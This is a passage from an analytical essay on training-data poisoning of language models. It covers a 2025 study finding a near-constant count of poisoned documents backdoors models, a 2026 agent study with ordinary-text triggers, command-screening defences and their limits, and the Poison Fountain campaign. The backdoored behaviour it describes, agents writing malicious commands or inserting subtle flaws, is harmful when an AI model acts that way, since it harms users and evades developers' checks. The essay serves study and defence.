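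- asking a person to confirm risky operations
- using a classifier to screen commands

These measures work regardless of how the attacker placed the poison or how many documents it took. They also work when the trigger is ordinary text that a developer can't simply delete from prompts, such as a file path in the user's request.

Since an agent may encounter the trigger many times, the checker has to be reliable. The largest agent in the study wrote the malicious command on 50.9% of single attempts with the ordinary-text trigger. If a checker missed 1% of those commands at random, about 0.5% of attempts would succeed. The chance of at least one success in 32 attempts would then be about 15%, if attempts were independent. In practice, the checker would probably treat the same command the same way each time, so it would stop nearly all of them or nearly none. One blocked command could also reveal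 the attack and let the developer block the attacker's server everywhere.

Monitoring is less useful when the damage is in the text the model writes. A coding agent that inserts a subtle flaw doesn't issue a forbidden command, and a chatbot that prefers one aircraft maker to another does nothing a checker could block. Hu and colleagues did not test backdoors that adapt malicious code to each project. A defender would have to review such code carefully and with suspicion.

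Anthropic's claim that poisoning favours the defender is therefore most convincing for a backdoor with a fixed trigger and a recognisable, dangerous action, because the defender has several chances to stop it. The claim is least convincing for a biased opinion with no trigger, which looks like ordinary text in the dataset and like an ordinary answer when the model gives it.

### Campaigns to poison AI

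Three months after the study appeared, opponents of AI launched Poison Fountain, the kind of project the authors had worried about in their ethics statement. Futurism reported in January 2026 that it gives website owners corrupted text to hide in their pages, where AI companies' crawlers will collect it. An insider told The Register that the text was computer code containing logic errors and other bugs, and that some members worked for major US AI companies. On the project's website, its members cite Geoffrey Hinton's view that machine intelligence threatens humanity and say they intend to damage such systems.

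Futurism's article doesn't mention the 250-document study. Even if the study encouraged Poison Fountain's organisers, it gives little support to their plan to make models worse in general. Souly and colleagues planted a response to one rare trigger and left the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged. Pretraining experiments by Halder and colleagues indicate that general damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, so a few hundred faulty pages should matter less as datasets grow.

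A 0.1% share of a 15-trillion-token dataset is 15 billion tokens, or about 15 million pages of 1,000 tokens, all of which would have to get past the filters. But Common Crawl stored only 564 documents in six months from the anti-AI websites that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues checked. Faulty pages might do more harm on an obscure subject, such as a little-used programming library, where they would compete with few correct ones, but the 2025 experiments did not test that either.

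Even so, the idea has attracted a following. Stuff's *Is data poisoning a new form of civil disobedience* (2026) compared it to earlier sabotage in labour disputes, such as hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. In August, TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* described a growing movement. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported that a Reddit group created in January had 46,000 followers.

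AdNews also reported that such groups had once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Search summaries usually draw on pages that the system retrieves when someone enters a query. If that happened here, the claim didn't need to be in any training data, so the episode isn't evidence of how many documents it takes to poison a model.

### Who has taken up the finding?

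Researchers have used the result in their own work. Graf and colleagues took 250 documents as their target when they calculated how many pages an attacker would need, then proposed defences for the route they had studied. Hu and colleagues cite the near-constant count to explain why filters need such high recall. Both arguments would be less pressing if attackers needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data.

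Some accounts of the study exaggerate it. Draganov and colleagues write that the 2025 study compromised "frontier models", although its largest model had 13 billion parameters. Such exaggeration can raise interest in defences, but it can also persuade would-be attackers that the attack is easier than anyone has shown.

Not every later defence should be credited to the paper. Microsoft's announcement of its scanner cites Anthropic's earlier work on backdoors that survive safety training, but not the 250-document study. UK AISI, an official body, has called for more work on defences, but it helped carry out the study, so its support isn't independent evidence that the result influenced anyone.

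The companies that train the largest models are best placed to act on the finding, but most of them keep their data filters secret. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company tightened its filters because of the paper, already had adequate ones, or did nothing.

### The agent study and the original reasons

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues, including two of the 2025 study's authors, demonstrated the kind of attack that the earlier study had not. This time the team also released the code.

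Two of the 2025 reasons for publishing don't apply to the new paper, because it demonstrates an end-to-end attack and its code is public. A third applies only partly, because Souly and colleagues could say that their attack was already in the literature, while Hu and colleagues present two parts of theirs as new, the way they write the poisoned documents and the use of ordinary text as a trigger.

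The other reasons for publishing still apply. Developers who assumed that post-training would clean up poisoned data now have evidence against that assumption, and the paper recommends a defence that doesn't depend on finding the poison. Access remains an obstacle, since the main attack used about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the largest agent wrote the command on only 1.4% of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. Other researchers can use the released code to reproduce the backdoor and test detectors on it, which they could not easily do with the 2025 models.

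The two papers should be judged separately. The first corrected an assumption about scale and demonstrated a behaviour with little practical value to an attacker. The second gives a method for producing a harmful behaviour, so its publication needs a stronger justification, and the 2025 ethics statement is not enough by itself.

### What can be said about the net benefit?

The harm the authors feared would be hard to observe. A working backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, and a failed attempt leaves almost no trace outside the developer's datasets. If someone read the paper in late 2025 and then published poisoned text, that text might not enter a model until 2026 or later. The lack of a known attack is therefore weak evidence that publication did no harm. Poison Fountain isn't strong evidence of harm either, because its organisers want something the study did not show to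 be possible.

Secrecy would probably have helped little. Few people could have repeated the pretraining experiment, but the same pattern appears in fine-tuning, which is far cheaper, and Tan and colleagues have since found it there too. Someone would probably have published the result before long, and a capable attacker could have found it privately. Meanwhile, developers who relied on dataset size for protection would have kept doing so.

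It is therefore reasonable to think that publishing the 2025 result was the right decision, given what the authors knew. But this doesn't show that defenders have gained more than attackers since then. To show that, developers would have to disclose what they changed and how much harmless poison, planted as a test, their filters and scanners now catch.
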